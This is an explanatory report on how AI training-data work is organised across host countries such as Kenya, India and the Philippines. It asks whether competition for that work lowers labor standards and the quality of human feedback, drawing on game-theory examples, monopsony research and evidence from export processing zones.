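# How countries competing for AI data work shape labor standards and oversight quality

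## What AI data work is and who competes for it

AI data work is paid human work that produces, labels, checks or ranks the data that companies use to train and test AI systems. Workers draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, transcribe recordings, mark abusive posts and pick the better of two chatbot answers. The AI companies that need this work (the clients) seldom employ the people who do it. They buy it from vendors, either outsourcing firms or online platforms, that find workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines, Venezuela and many other host countries. Several governments are trying to attract more of this business, which raises the questions of whether the competition pushes worker protections down and whether poorly protected workers give AI systems poorer guidance.

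### From a client's request to a trained model

Suppose a client wants its chatbot to explain rental contracts better. Its engineers collect questions that tenants might ask, have the current model write two answers to each, and draft guidelines that define a good answer as correct, easy to follow and free of invented clauses. They send the batch to a vendor. The vendor assigns each pair to a worker, say in Nairobi, who reads both answers and clicks on the one they judge better under the guidelines. This recorded choice is called a preference label. The vendor may show the same pair to other workers, or have a reviewer check a sample, before it returns the labels.

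The client pools many thousands of labels, so any single one has almost no effect. The pooled labels train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by how much a person would probably like it. Then the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the last stage, no person looks at each answer because the reward model does the scoring. If many workers shared a habit, such as favoring longer answers whether or not they were right, that habit can pass through the reward model into the chatbot.

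Clients now buy some of these judgments from doctors, lawyers and programmers, and generate others with AI models, but the steps are much the same. According to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), workers who compare responses look at tone, ethical norms and possible harm as well as accuracy. Careless work is hard to spot because several of these criteria have no correct answer to check against.

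Workers often know little about the rest of the chain. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation which found that Kenyans labeling data on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large American vendor. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the Indian research institute Aapti for the German development agency GIZ, reports that African participants in its consultations described annotation tasks that arrive with no explanation of what the data is for. Workers who don't know the purpose of the data have only the guidelines to go on when a case is unclear.

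### Other tasks, and why moderation is different

Annotation, or labeling data, is the oldest and probably the most familiar of the other tasks. Workers outline vehicles and pedestrians frame by frame for self-driving cars, and transcribe speech and tag sounds for voice assistants. These tasks usually have a right answer that a second person could confirm. Output rating starts once a model exists, when raters judge single answers or search results for accuracy and safety. Clients keep ordering more ratings because models are used in new situations and their performance drifts.

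In safety labeling, workers sort text or images into categories such as hateful, violent or sexual, so the client can train a filter or teach a model what to refuse. Kenyan staff at Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, did this for the systems behind ChatGPT and were paid less than two dollars an hour.

Content moderation looks similar to RLHF work, but its purpose is to decide, in near real time, whether a post on a social network stays up. Most writers still count it as data work because platforms use records of past decisions to train automated detection systems. The daily experience is quite different, though. Much of what a moderator sees, hour after hour, is killings, abuse and threats, while someone comparing two chatbot answers mostly reads machine-written text on ordinary subjects. But some batches are designed to provoke a model into producing harmful material, and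 safety labeling can be as grim as moderation.

The difference matters for interpreting the evidence, most of which concerns moderators. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 81 African workers, of whom 78 were content moderators (18 of them also labeled data) and three did labeling only. Findings on trauma from such a sample do not apply to RLHF work without separate evidence. Findings on contracts and management probably apply better, since the same firms sell both services. Union members who worked on the study added that someone hired as a "customer service representative" may do annotation, moderation and customer support in the same job.

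### Outsourcing firms and crowdwork platforms

A business process outsourcing (BPO) firm employs staff, often in another country, to do office work for other companies. Call centers are the best-known example. Staff usually work in an office under team leaders and quality auditors, and many have short contracts. A crowdwork platform is a website that gives tasks to self-employed people anywhere and usually pays by the task. Software does most of the managing on these platforms by allocating tasks, scoring the results and determining who keeps access.

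Labor law is much easier to enforce against a BPO firm than against a platform. A BPO firm has an address and a payroll in the host country, so an inspector can visit it and a dismissed worker can sue it. A platform may have neither, and most employment law does not cover its workers because they are independent contractors.

Companies do not always fit these categories. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026) lists Appen and TELUS Digital as BPO firms, while GIZ in places counts both as platforms. Microsoft runs its own platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, but workers can enter it only through vendors such as Clickworker or Appen, so they can end up dealing with two companies without being employed by either. Egyptian respondents to the survey in *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) had used Microsoft's platform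 more than any other.

Silva's research for SOMO, an organisation that studies multinational companies, also gives the best picture of the companies that buy data work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors. Amazon uses 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, wherever they send the work. Silva relied on public information, so the true number of vendors is likely higher. With that many vendors, a client can move work from one to another fairly easily.

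### How many people, and where

Nobody has a reliable count of AI data workers. The most commonly cited figure is also the most misleading, because it counts online gig workers of every kind. *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study by Datta and Chen (2023), estimates that there are 154 to 435 million of these workers. Du and Okolo cite the World Bank's estimate as 150 to 430 million data laborers. The sociologist Casilli (2023) points out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the estimate covers freelancing as well as small piecework tasks, so a freelance web designer would count.

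The two ends of the range also come from different methods. Datta and Chen based the lower estimate on web scraping and website traffic, a method that leaves out China, according to a slide deck on the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*. The upper estimate comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people who do such work for less than ten hours a week. Neither number measures how many people label data. GIZ refers to "millions" without giving a count, and the evidence supports little more precise than that.

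National figures are not much more reliable. Early in 2023 the news site Context put India's annotators at 50,000 freelancers on platforms and 20,000 full-time employees. The Wire's *India's Data Workers* gives the same split for 2024 and attributes it to the staffing company TeamLease. *AI data jobs attract highly skilled Indians*, an article hosted by the vendor iMerit, gives the same total of 70,000 and cites a 2025 report by Nasscom, the Indian IT industry association. Since the industry is widely described as booming, an unchanged total across three years suggests that these sources are repeating one old estimate.

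Forecasts for India vary even more. Nasscom expected the country to serve over $7 billion of the world market by 2030. A market research firm cited by ThePrint valued the Indian market at $419 million in 2025 and projects $603 million by 2032. The two may define the market differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than tenfold.

Oxford Economics estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, and that the world market was worth between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion. The study draws partly on data from Scale AI, which has an interest in the industry looking large. The US estimate is almost three times the Indian figure, probably because the two measure different things and the US one includes anyone who worked a few hours on a platform.

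The location of AI data work is better documented than its volume. GIZ names India, Pakistan and Bangladesh in South Asia; the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia in Southeast Asia; Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and mainly Venezuela and Argentina in Latin America. Pidoux and colleagues worked with a union of content moderators to map the industry in Africa and identified 17 moderation and annotation firms. Ten have active operations on the continent, across 43 of its 55 countries, and mostly serve North American and European clients. Six of the 17 have their headquarters in Africa. However, a firm's presence in a country does not show how many people label data there, and the researchers know of no official statistics that do.

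Surveys agree more on who the workers are. In Egypt, 74 percent of respondents were between 18 and 34, and 60 percent had a science or technical degree. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) surveyed or interviewed 220 workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela, and again found highly educated workers in economic hardship. Most of these workers cannot put their training to better use in their local economies.

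### Why governments want the work

That surplus of educated young people is the main reason governments compete. Kenya's policy presents outsourcing as an answer to youth unemployment, and Pidoux and colleagues link this to official goodwill toward firms such as Sama and Teleperformance. The work also brings in export income from foreign clients, and it is cheap to start. A vendor needs computers, an internet connection and some training, while a garment exporter needs machines and a route to a port. The founder of Tika Data, an Indian vendor, told Context that he set up in small towns and villages because costs were lower there.

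Datta and Chen found that six in ten gig workers live in smaller cities. They recommend online gig work as a short-term measure for women and young people in places without enough local jobs, but warn that the work is sporadic and often doesn't lead to a career.

Some workers value these jobs. A woman with a master's degree in a small town in Kerala told Context that a full-time annotation job at about $220 a month was the best option she had. A Nigerian rater in the same article earned roughly four times the national minimum wage, but complained that his employer tracked his day to the second and did not pay for most overtime.

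China's policy, by contrast, backs government-created labeling "bases" and treats labeling as a high-tech industry for educated staff, according to the summary accompanying CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2024). MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports that the authorities announced 32 more pilot cities in August 2026, for a total of 39. In India and the Philippines, automation has begun to take over tasks in the older outsourcing trades, as CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes. That presumably gives both governments more reason to pursue newer kinds of work.

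Low entry costs make it easy for a host country to lose the work. If one country can set up a labeling office in a few months, so can its neighbor, and clients have no factory to give up when they leave.

### Two separate links

Labor standards are the rules on pay, hours, safety, dismissal and unions. A government can weaken them without repealing any law, by sending fewer inspectors or by leaving a new kind of worker outside the existing rules. Platform workers have often been left out in this way. In June 2026 the member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention 193 to change this, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) explains that the convention covers pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers.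 Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) adds that it applies to platform workers whatever their employment status. However, the convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

The first claim to test is that competition for data work lowers labor standards in host countries, in law or in enforcement. Silva argues that companies can shift this work across borders quickly, which presses countries to weaken protections and risks a race to the bottom, in which each country lowers its standards because its rivals do or might. The second claim is that worse conditions reduce oversight quality and so lead to worse models. Oversight quality means how closely the human judgments used to train and check a model match what they are meant to measure.

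Labor standards and the quality of the work could each decline without the other. If a host country stopped inspecting its outsourcing offices, hours could lengthen while the labels stayed as accurate as before. This could easily happen if the vendor checks every batch, if several workers judge each item so that their errors cancel out, or if the staff are graduates without better job options. Some of what GIZ describes fits this pattern. Workers must often reach 98 or 99 percent accuracy, and those who fall short may lose their jobs or have to work extra hours. In such an office, harsh treatment is itself a form of quality control, though not necessarily a good one.

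Tired and hurried people may also label badly where no government has lowered a standard to win a contract. Datta and Chen observe that online gig work resembles the informal work that has long been normal in poorer countries, and that over 90 percent of the workforce in low-income countries is informal. Such countries have few labor protections to give up in competing for work. The price a client pays can also put pressure on workers, including in rich countries. Silva cites reports that GlobalLogic, a vendor, dismissed workers in the United States who were improving Google's Gemini models and had raised concerns about pay and conditions.

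If bad working conditions reduce the quality of the labels, clients have a commercial reason to pay for better conditions, whatever host countries do. Otherwise, the case for protecting data workers rests on the workers' own interests, and clients are unlikely to make it unprompted.

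## Why competition between host countries could lower protections

People have worried for at least a century that countries will undercut one another on labor standards. The 1919 treaty that founded the ILO stated that a nation's failure to adopt humane labor conditions hinders other nations that want to improve theirs (Menashe 2020, *The Race to the Bottom Revisited*). Protections such as overtime pay and sick leave make work more expensive, so a government that wants to attract jobs has a reason to keep those protections weak. The strength of this incentive depends mostly on how much work would move in response.

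### A game between two hosts

Suppose two countries each host data work worth 50, and each government chooses strong or weak protections. Under weak protections, workers lose 30 percent of the value of the work their country hosts, through effects such as lower pay or longer hours. A country with weak protections also attracts a share m of the other's work if the other has strong protections. If both have weak protections, neither is cheaper and no work moves. Each government wants to maximize the value of the work it hosts minus its workers' losses.

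Two hosts with strong protections get 50 each, and two with weak protections get 35 each. If only one host weakens its protections, it draws a share m of its rival's work, so its own work is worth 50 + 50m. It keeps 70 percent of that, or 35(1 + m), while its rival gets 50(1 − m).

| Share of the rival's work drawn (m) | Lone weak host gets | Lone strong host gets | Which outcome lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
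| 0.20 | 42 | 40 | Both strong |
| 0.35 | 47.25 | 32.5 | Both strong or both weak |
| 0.60 | 56 | 20 | Both weak |
| 1.00 | 70 | 0 | Both weak |

With m = 1, all the work goes to the cheaper host. The governments then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by weakening protections whatever the other does, so both end up with 35 when they could have had 50.

With a smaller m, a host's best choice can depend on what its rival does. If the rival has strong protections, a host gains by weakening its own only when 35(1 + m) is more than 50, which requires m above about 0.43. If the rival has weak protections, the host gains by weakening when 35 is more than 50(1 − m), which requires m above 0.30. Below 0.30, neither host has a reason to weaken. Between 0.30 and about 0.43, each host does best by matching the other, so protections can stay strong in both countries or weak in both.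 This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's example of hunters who catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

Hyde (2004), in *A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards*, argues that labor standards are generally a stag hunt. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh would all be better off with their children in school, but a country that broke ranks could capture investment linked to child labor. Another legal scholar, Guy Davidov, replied that poorer countries can often attract investment only by offering cheaper labor, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In terms of the example, they disagree about the size of m. In a later article, *The International Labor Organization in the Stag Hunt for Global Labor Rights*, Hyde argues that most very low standards bring a country no trade advantage.

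The middle range matters for data work because many data workers, especially those on platforms, started out with few protections. Two hosts that start with weak protections will keep them at any m above 0.30, without either government lowering its standards. If the same two hosts had started with strong protections, they would have kept them up to an m of 0.43.

The thresholds also depend on how much weight a government gives to its workers' losses. If those losses are a share c of the value hosted, the thresholds are c and c/(1 − c). A government that counts only half of a 30 percent loss behaves as if c were 0.15, which lowers the thresholds to 0.15 and about 0.18. A race to the bottom is therefore more likely where workers have little political influence.

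Governments also face this choice more than once, which Menashe sees as one way to avoid a decline in protections. Suppose m = 1 and each host would respond to a cut by keeping its own protections weak forever. A host that cuts protections gets 70 once and then 35 a year, while a host that keeps them gets 50 every year. Keeping them is better for a government that values next year's income at more than about 57 percent of this year's. But this requires that each government can see what the other is doing and that there aren't too many of them. Hyde notes that small groups cooperate in laboratory stag hunts and large groups do not.

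Many countries host data work. If a lone weak host could draw the same share, m, from each of four strong rivals, it would gain whenever m was above about 0.11. Size also matters. A host with work worth 10, facing a strong rival with 90, gains by weakening once m passes about 0.05. The large host would never gain by undercutting the small one, because even if it took all the work it would keep only 70 of the 100, less than the 90 it already had.

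Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Race to the Bottom, From the Bottom*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, higher standards reduce a country's output. When a large exporter sells less, the world price rises, and the exporter recovers some of the cost. A small exporter doesn't affect the price, so it chooses low standards. Whether large exporters then lower their own standards depends on how demand in the importing countries responds to price, so Chau and Kanbur conclude that a race is "possible but not inevitable."

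### How easily the work can move

The example leaves out the time and effort of moving, which lower m. A client that changes vendors has to explain its guidelines again, wait for new workers to learn them, and check the first batches closely. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes how the AI company Hugging Face bought preference labels, which were delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks were for calibration, and the goal was to see the model improving by week four or five. Changing vendors halfway through would have wasted most of the contract. Changing between contracts is probably much easier, since a new project needs some calibration anyway.

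Shared language and trust keep some work in the same country for longer. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compared data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela through questionnaires and interviews. French clients sent long or confidential projects to firms in Madagascar, a former French colony where about a quarter of people speak French, and these relationships could last a few years. Venezuelans mostly did short tasks for international platforms and had no lasting relationship with any client. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that clients prefer platforms when they need volume and variety, and longer-term vendors when they need accuracy or secrecy.

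Even workers who share a language may not be interchangeable. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay over three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Mushro surveyed only 30 workers and is affiliated with a data vendor, Sapien AI, but a client that needs a particular accent clearly can't get it in every country.

Clothing manufacturing and call centers are useful comparisons for AI data work. Clothing orders move between countries even though the goods have to be shipped. In 2013, the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,136 workers. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) cites a commentator according to whom the stricter safety enforcement that followed seems to have moved some orders to Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia. Call centers need no shipping, but their staff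 must speak the customer's language and work during the customer's daytime hours.

Simple labeling, such as drawing boxes around cars in images, is probably easier to move between countries than sewing or call-center work. It doesn't require a port or fluent English, and it can usually wait until morning. Comparing chatbot answers in English can move among countries with enough good readers of English. Moderation in a local language is more like call-center work because it depends on language skills and can't wait. Tubaro and colleagues found that companies in Madagascar and Egypt had added data services to an outsourcing trade that dates from the 1990s. A country with call centers already has offices, managers and foreign contacts, so it can quickly begin competing for data work.

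One French worker in their study checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client was American, the platform Chinese, and the job site Japanese. A Spanish firm handled recruiting, and an Italian firm handled daily management. Any of these companies could presumably have been in another country, but the worker had to understand French.

Similarity between countries may matter more than distance. Im and McLaren cite research on South Korea, where the minimum wage rose sharply in 2017 and 2018. Korean firms with foreign affiliates cut jobs at home and moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries in East Asia. By this logic, a Kenyan government would worry most about other countries with educated English speakers who work for low wages.

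### How much a client would save

A client also needs a financial reason to move, and that depends on labor's share of the price. If a vendor spends half its price on labor, protections that raise labor costs by 20 percent would raise the price by 10 percent. A client that used to pay $10 million a year would then pay $11 million, so it could save $1 million a year by moving to a host country without the new rules. If moving cost $2 million in training and delays, the client would need two years to recover that cost, which is longer than many projects last.

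Labor's actual share of revenue varies, and vendors rarely publish it. For the American vendor Innodata, edgar.tools' *INNODATA INC* lists direct operating costs of $152 million on revenue of $252 million in 2025, or about 60 percent. Those costs include more than wages, so labor's share was lower.

Large AI companies spend enough on data for small price differences to add up. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* puts total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year. The head of Labelbox, a vendor with an interest in a high figure, told the podcast Cognitive Revolution that every leading Western AI developer spends over $1 billion a year on training data. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that people cost more than computing power in training the most advanced models. A 10% saving on $1 billion would be $100 million,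 enough to justify a purchasing manager's time. However, much of this money pays for expert input, and the low-wage part may be too small for a client to bother relocating it.

Governments can also compete without lowering labor standards, for example by offering tax breaks or cheap office space. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report for 2026, warns that generous incentives for AI investment may strain government budgets. If subsidies are enough to win the work, taxpayers bear the cost instead of workers.

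### Few buyers and many workers

A few clients are large enough to influence the terms they are offered, which the two-host game leaves out. Innodata, a data vendor, counts roughly 20 organizations worldwide that develop the most advanced models. A single customer provided about 58 percent of the company's revenue in 2025, up from 48 percent the year before, according to its annual filing. A vendor that depends so heavily on one customer can hardly refuse it a price cut, and in a country that hosts many such vendors, one client's decision may affect thousands of jobs. Tubaro and colleagues draw on research into other industries in which large buyers encourage suppliers to compete and to build more capacity than the buyers need, which keeps pay low.

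Monopsony is a buyer's power to set the price of what it buys, including labor. Economists measure an employer's monopsony power by how many workers leave when pay falls. In a fully competitive market, an employer that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose all its workers. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform where workers can change employers with a click. They used pay differences across a large set of posted tasks and reanalyzed five experiments that had randomized pay. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, which means that an employer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses only about 1 percent of the labor offered to it. By the textbook formula, an employer that fully used this power would pay workers about 9 percent of the value their work adds.

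Real buyers may well not go that far. Roughly three quarters of Mechanical Turk workers live in the United States, so the estimate doesn't measure conditions in a labeling office in Nairobi. But it shows that workers can have very little bargaining power even in an online market that looks competitive.

Monopsony makes low pay possible without any race between governments, because a buyer with this power can hold pay down wherever the workers live. Sachenbacher and Salim Wagner's *A new form of 'racing to the bottom'?* describes something like this, with data workers in many countries competing directly for tasks while pay falls. But monopsony also weakens the economic case against protections. If a client pays well below what the work is worth to it, a minimum wage can come out of the client's margin, and the work remains worth buying. The client may still threaten to leave. The threat is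 most credible if another host offers equally good workers without the minimum wage, so the number of similar hosts matters here too.

### Why foreign clients might raise standards

Some economists expect competition for foreign business to improve working conditions. In Im and McLaren's model, employers divide tasks among countries by cost, and governments can require better conditions than employers would offer, though this lowers wages. Two forces push standards up when a country opens to trade. Incomes rise, and workers with more money care more about comfort and safety. A country with distinctive skills can also pass part of the cost of better conditions on to foreign buyers.

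When many hosts offer the same skills, each new host pushes wages down, and any government that tightens its rules loses work to other hosts. With enough identical hosts, all the gains from trade go to the rich client country. Standards in the host countries fall back to where they would have been without trade, but no lower. By contrast, a new rival with different skills raises standards.

This is partly reassuring, but the model assumes that employers compete for workers, and that this competition balances pay and comfort efficiently even without regulation. That assumption fails under monopsony. "Without trade" is also an odd baseline for data work, since many host countries have few AI companies of their own and would have little data work to regulate. An earlier companion paper, Im and McLaren (2021), found no significant effect of globalization on collective-bargaining rights, which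 fits neither a steep race to the bottom nor a strong improvement.

Foreign business may also bring better employers. Im and McLaren cite a survey in Indonesia, where foreign investment had expanded the textile and clothing industry. Workers in that industry earned much more than farm workers and more often said their conditions had improved, but farm work is a low standard for comparison. In Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues found that data workers earned about as much as others in local outsourcing, often on short contracts and with late payments, so data work there is not clearly a better job for an educated worker.

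Clients can demand better conditions directly, through codes of conduct that their vendors must follow. Pidoux and colleagues cite research finding that outsourcing firms do improve conditions when clients insist. In *Labour Standards in Global Production Networks*, Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter report that the wider literature shows private codes can bring some improvement in benefits, hours and safety, but not necessarily in the right to organize and bargain. A client worried about its reputation has more reason to fix problems a journalist could photograph than to help workers form a union that could ask for more money.

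The last argument concerns quality. If clients will pay extra for labels from well-treated workers, weak protections attract less work, and m could even be negative. Menashe reviews studies that link limits on working time and rules on dismissal to higher productivity, at least in some countries and mainly over the long term. But the argument depends on clients being able to tell what causes bad labels. One platform in Tubaro and colleagues' study limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in international projects, partly because of allegedly poor work, which the researchers attributed to power cuts, slow internet and old computers.

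### Three ways to weaken protections

A government under pressure can weaken its written laws, enforce them less strictly or decide against a new rule, and each choice would show up differently in the data.

Cuts to written law, such as shorter notice periods or a minimum-wage exemption for exporters, are the easiest to find because each has a date and a text. Researchers at Cambridge have coded such changes for 117 countries from 1970 to 2013, but most AI data work came later. If competition caused the cuts, they should follow similar cuts in rival countries and favor industries that can move abroad. A cut that covers every employer, including hospitals and farms, more likely has a domestic cause.

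A country can weaken labor protections without changing the law by relaxing enforcement. Signs would include fewer inspections per thousand workplaces, smaller fines and slower courts. Comparing outsourcing firms with local businesses that can't move would help identify the cause, since a general budget cut would affect both groups, while favoritism toward foreign clients would affect only the outsourcing firms. Counts of violations can mislead, because inspectors who stop visiting workplaces will record fewer of them. Rival countries can't easily see weaker enforcement either, so it is hard to respond to or forbid by agreement. Davies and Vadlamannati's *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* finds that countries follow one another more in enforcement than in law.

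The third form, often called regulatory chill, leaves almost no trace. A ministry considers bringing platform workers under the labor code, hears that vendors might leave, and drops the idea. An index of labor law would look the same as if nobody had proposed a change. Evidence would have to come from withdrawn bills, lobbying letters that mention relocation, and comparisons with countries whose employers cannot relocate. Ratification of the ILO's new convention on platform work could offer such a comparison. If fear of losing work matters, countries that depend heavily on mobile data work should be slower to ratify than similar countries that don't. The two-host game also predicts chill in an industry that began with few rules, since the hosts have no protections to cut and neither wants to be the first to add them.

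## What export processing zones did to labor standards

Governments have competed for factories since at least the 1970s, and one of their main tools has been the export processing zone (EPZ), an area where exporting firms get tax, customs or regulatory privileges. In *The impact of export processing zones on employment, wages and labour conditions*, Cirera and Lakshman (2014) cite ILO figures showing that 25 countries had zones in 1975 and 130 had them by 2006. About 66 million people then worked in them, 40 million of them in China. Zones are a good place to look for a race to the bottom because governments set them up to attract firms that could have gone to another country.

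### How a zone works

A clothing company that imports fabric normally pays duty on it. In a zone, the fabric enters duty-free, workers sew it into shirts, and the shirts leave the country without export tax. The government may add a tax holiday, cheap electricity or a subsidized building. It gives up revenue and hopes to get jobs and foreign currency in return.

*Special Economic Zones* (Farole and Akinci 2011) defines zones as areas where the rules of business differ from those in the rest of the country. The definition covers fenced industrial estates of less than 100 hectares, as in Bangladesh. It also covers single factories, which can have zone status anywhere in Mauritius and Mexico, and the Chinese zone of Shenzhen, which grew from a fishing village into a city of 14 million.

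The special rules in export processing zones don't necessarily cover labor. The ILO's *Employment, labour relations and working conditions in EPZs*, a report from the late 1990s, found that national labor law applied to zones in most countries that had them, although several governments had made exceptions.

Mauritius kept its labor law in the zones but loosened it. A zone employer could require seven consecutive days of work instead of six, and could put women on night shifts, which the law prohibited elsewhere. Overtime pay began only after 45 hours in a week, so a ten-hour day did not earn extra by itself. Zone employers were also exempt from the rule that employers give the government four months' notice of job cuts.

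In 1994, Zimbabwe removed its zones from both the Labour Relations Act and the labor ministry's jurisdiction. Namibia excluded its zones from the Labour Act in 1995. After negotiating with the unions, it applied the act to the zones again but banned strikes there for five years. In 1996, Panama tried by decree to exempt zone firms from bargaining with unions during their first five years, but opposition forced it to amend the decree several times. The time limits suggest that Namibia and Panama thought they could grant union rights later, once investors had settled in.

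### Bangladesh's ban on zone unions

Bangladesh was one of the few countries to exclude its zones from labor law openly. Section 11A of the act that governs its zone authority let the government exempt a zone from all or part of four older laws on employment terms, industrial relations, factories and boilers by publishing a notice in the official gazette. The government used this power to exempt zones from the Industrial Relations Ordinance of 1969, which gave workers in other sectors the right to organize and bargain. The Board of Investment told investors in its guide that the law forbade unions in the zones. Two ILO committees found the exclusion incompatible with Convention 87, which protects the right to form and join unions.

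Zone workers still had some protection. The zone authority issued instructions to investors on minimum wages, leave, dismissal, clinics and grievances, and national law still governed compensation for injuries. But workers could not bargain collectively over any of this, and the authority that wrote the instructions also ran the zones.

Farole (2011) reports in *Special Economic Zones in Africa* that zone workers in Bangladesh gained more legal rights from 2004 onward. The country's EPZ Labour Act of 2019 then gave the zones their own labor code, with workers' welfare associations in place of ordinary trade unions. So the outright ban ended, but zone workers still came under different rules from other workers.

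The written exemption was a poor guide to working conditions. Cirera and Lakshman describe a study by Kabeer and Mahmud, who compared garment workers inside and outside the zones around Dhaka in 2001. About 5 percent of zone workers belonged to a union, even though the government had suspended their right to organize, compared with 1 percent of workers outside, who still had that right. Only 30 percent of zone workers worked more than ten hours a day, compared with 72 percent in Dhaka's other garment factories, and zone workers earned more. Zone workers might still have won better terms if they had been free to organize, but stronger legal rights did not give other garment workers better conditions.

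### Conditions inside and outside the fence

Kabeer and Mahmud's study is one of 59 in a systematic review by Cirera and Lakshman, who set out to collect all the research on zones and labor in developing countries. They searched academic databases and the ILO's collection in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and found 1,393 studies, or 1,080 without duplicates. They planned to include studies of wages or working conditions only if they compared zone workers with similar workers elsewhere. Few did this properly, so they also admitted weaker comparisons, and some studies with no comparison, mainly for context.

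They then graded the evidence. Wage studies ranked low if they only compared the average wage inside a zone with the average outside, and higher if they compared wages within the same industry. The best studies also accounted for each worker's skills.

Studies more often found higher pay inside the zones than lower pay. The five that found lower pay included studies of Kenya, clothing factories in Mauritius and the Mexican border city of Tijuana. In the better studies, zone workers clearly earned more than informal workers, but not consistently more or less than other formal workers. In Madagascar, for example, one study found that zone workers earned more than informal workers but less than workers in other private firms. Whether a zone job was an improvement therefore depended on what the worker would otherwise have been doing, which for some was not working at all. In a Chinese survey,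 46 percent of zone workers had not been working before.

Long hours were common in zones, but often outside them too. Of eight studies that compared the two, three found shorter hours in zones, three found longer hours, and two found little difference. In Kenya, 10 percent of zone workers and 18 percent of others worked more than 49 hours a week. In Madagascar, zone workers averaged 53 hours a week, against 44 in other private industry, and in five Indian states and regions they worked about half an hour more each day. The two studies that found little difference are weak, since one compared Indian hours with the legal limit and the other compared official guidelines in Liberia and Ghana. These figures don't show whether workers could refuse the extra hours, but studies of Mauritius and Shenzhen reported that overtime was compulsory.

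The results on unions are just as mixed. Four studies found higher union membership inside the zones, two found about the same and two found lower. Yet there is ample evidence that governments and employers obstructed zone unions. Besides Bangladesh, the review lists legal restrictions in Namibia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Togo and Colombia, and anti-union discrimination in many more countries. Membership was probably not consistently lower in the zones because unions were weak outside them too. In a Honduran survey, most zone workers who stayed out of unions either disliked them or feared trouble with management, and only the fear suggests a lack of freedom.

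Findings on health depend heavily on the comparison group. In another part of the Honduran survey, 44.6 percent of women in zone jobs reported recent health problems, compared with 7.1 percent of women who had applied for them. But the applicants may have been out of work or in less hazardous jobs, so the gap doesn't show that zone factories were worse than other factories. A stronger survey in the Dominican Republic found that zone work made women more likely to be hospitalized. It also linked zone jobs to better health in the rest of the household, through health benefits or preventive care. In Tijuana, one study found no difference in depression between zone workers and other women, and another found no difference in illness.

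Cirera and Lakshman conclude that, in some cases, bad conditions came from legal exemptions or weak national enforcement rather than anything specific to zones. They acknowledge that most of the studies with a comparison group covered about a dozen countries and often focused on the clothing industry. Researchers may also have picked zones already known for labor disputes, which would make zones look worse than they are. Many studies couldn't separate the effect of a zone from the effect of its industry, because some industries operated only inside zones. Some of the research was decades old, though the studies from the 2000s did not show better conditions than those from the 1980s and 1990s.

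A comparison within one country also can't detect a decline that affects the whole country. If a government cut labor inspections everywhere to please its zone investors, conditions would get worse both inside and outside the zones, and the difference between them might not change. The review is good evidence against the popular view that zones are uniquely bad workplaces, but it doesn't show whether competition held down standards nationally.

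### Enforcement and the kind of employer

By 2011, the main problem had shifted from written law to enforcement. Farole found that most zone programs complied with ILO standards on paper and had the same labor rules as the rest of the economy, but that enforcement lagged. The ILO had found an example in the 1990s in Sri Lanka, where the law recognized freedom of association but union representatives said that security guards would not let organizers into the zones.

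Farole reports that labor standards and their enforcement tended to be better inside the zones than outside in most low-income countries, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. He sees a serious risk of a race to the bottom in enforcement, mainly in traditional assembly zones, where countries compete hardest for firms that care about cost and can easily leave. In clothing, foreign buyers' codes of conduct were beginning to matter more than the zone authority's own rules, though some of those buyers kept asking for lower prices.

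A country's choice of investors affects the pressure it comes under. The ILO's *Export processing zones in historical perspective* distinguishes firms that compete on price from firms that compete on quality. Wages are a large share of costs for firms that compete on price, so they try to hold wages down and respond to competition by making people work harder. They tend to have high staff turnover, absenteeism and waste, and are more likely to look for zones with low pay, no unions and weak labor administration. Firms that compete on quality, such as electronics makers that tolerate no defects, use expensive machines and materials. They save more by using these well than by paying workers less, and the ILO found that their wages, training and safety were above national norms.

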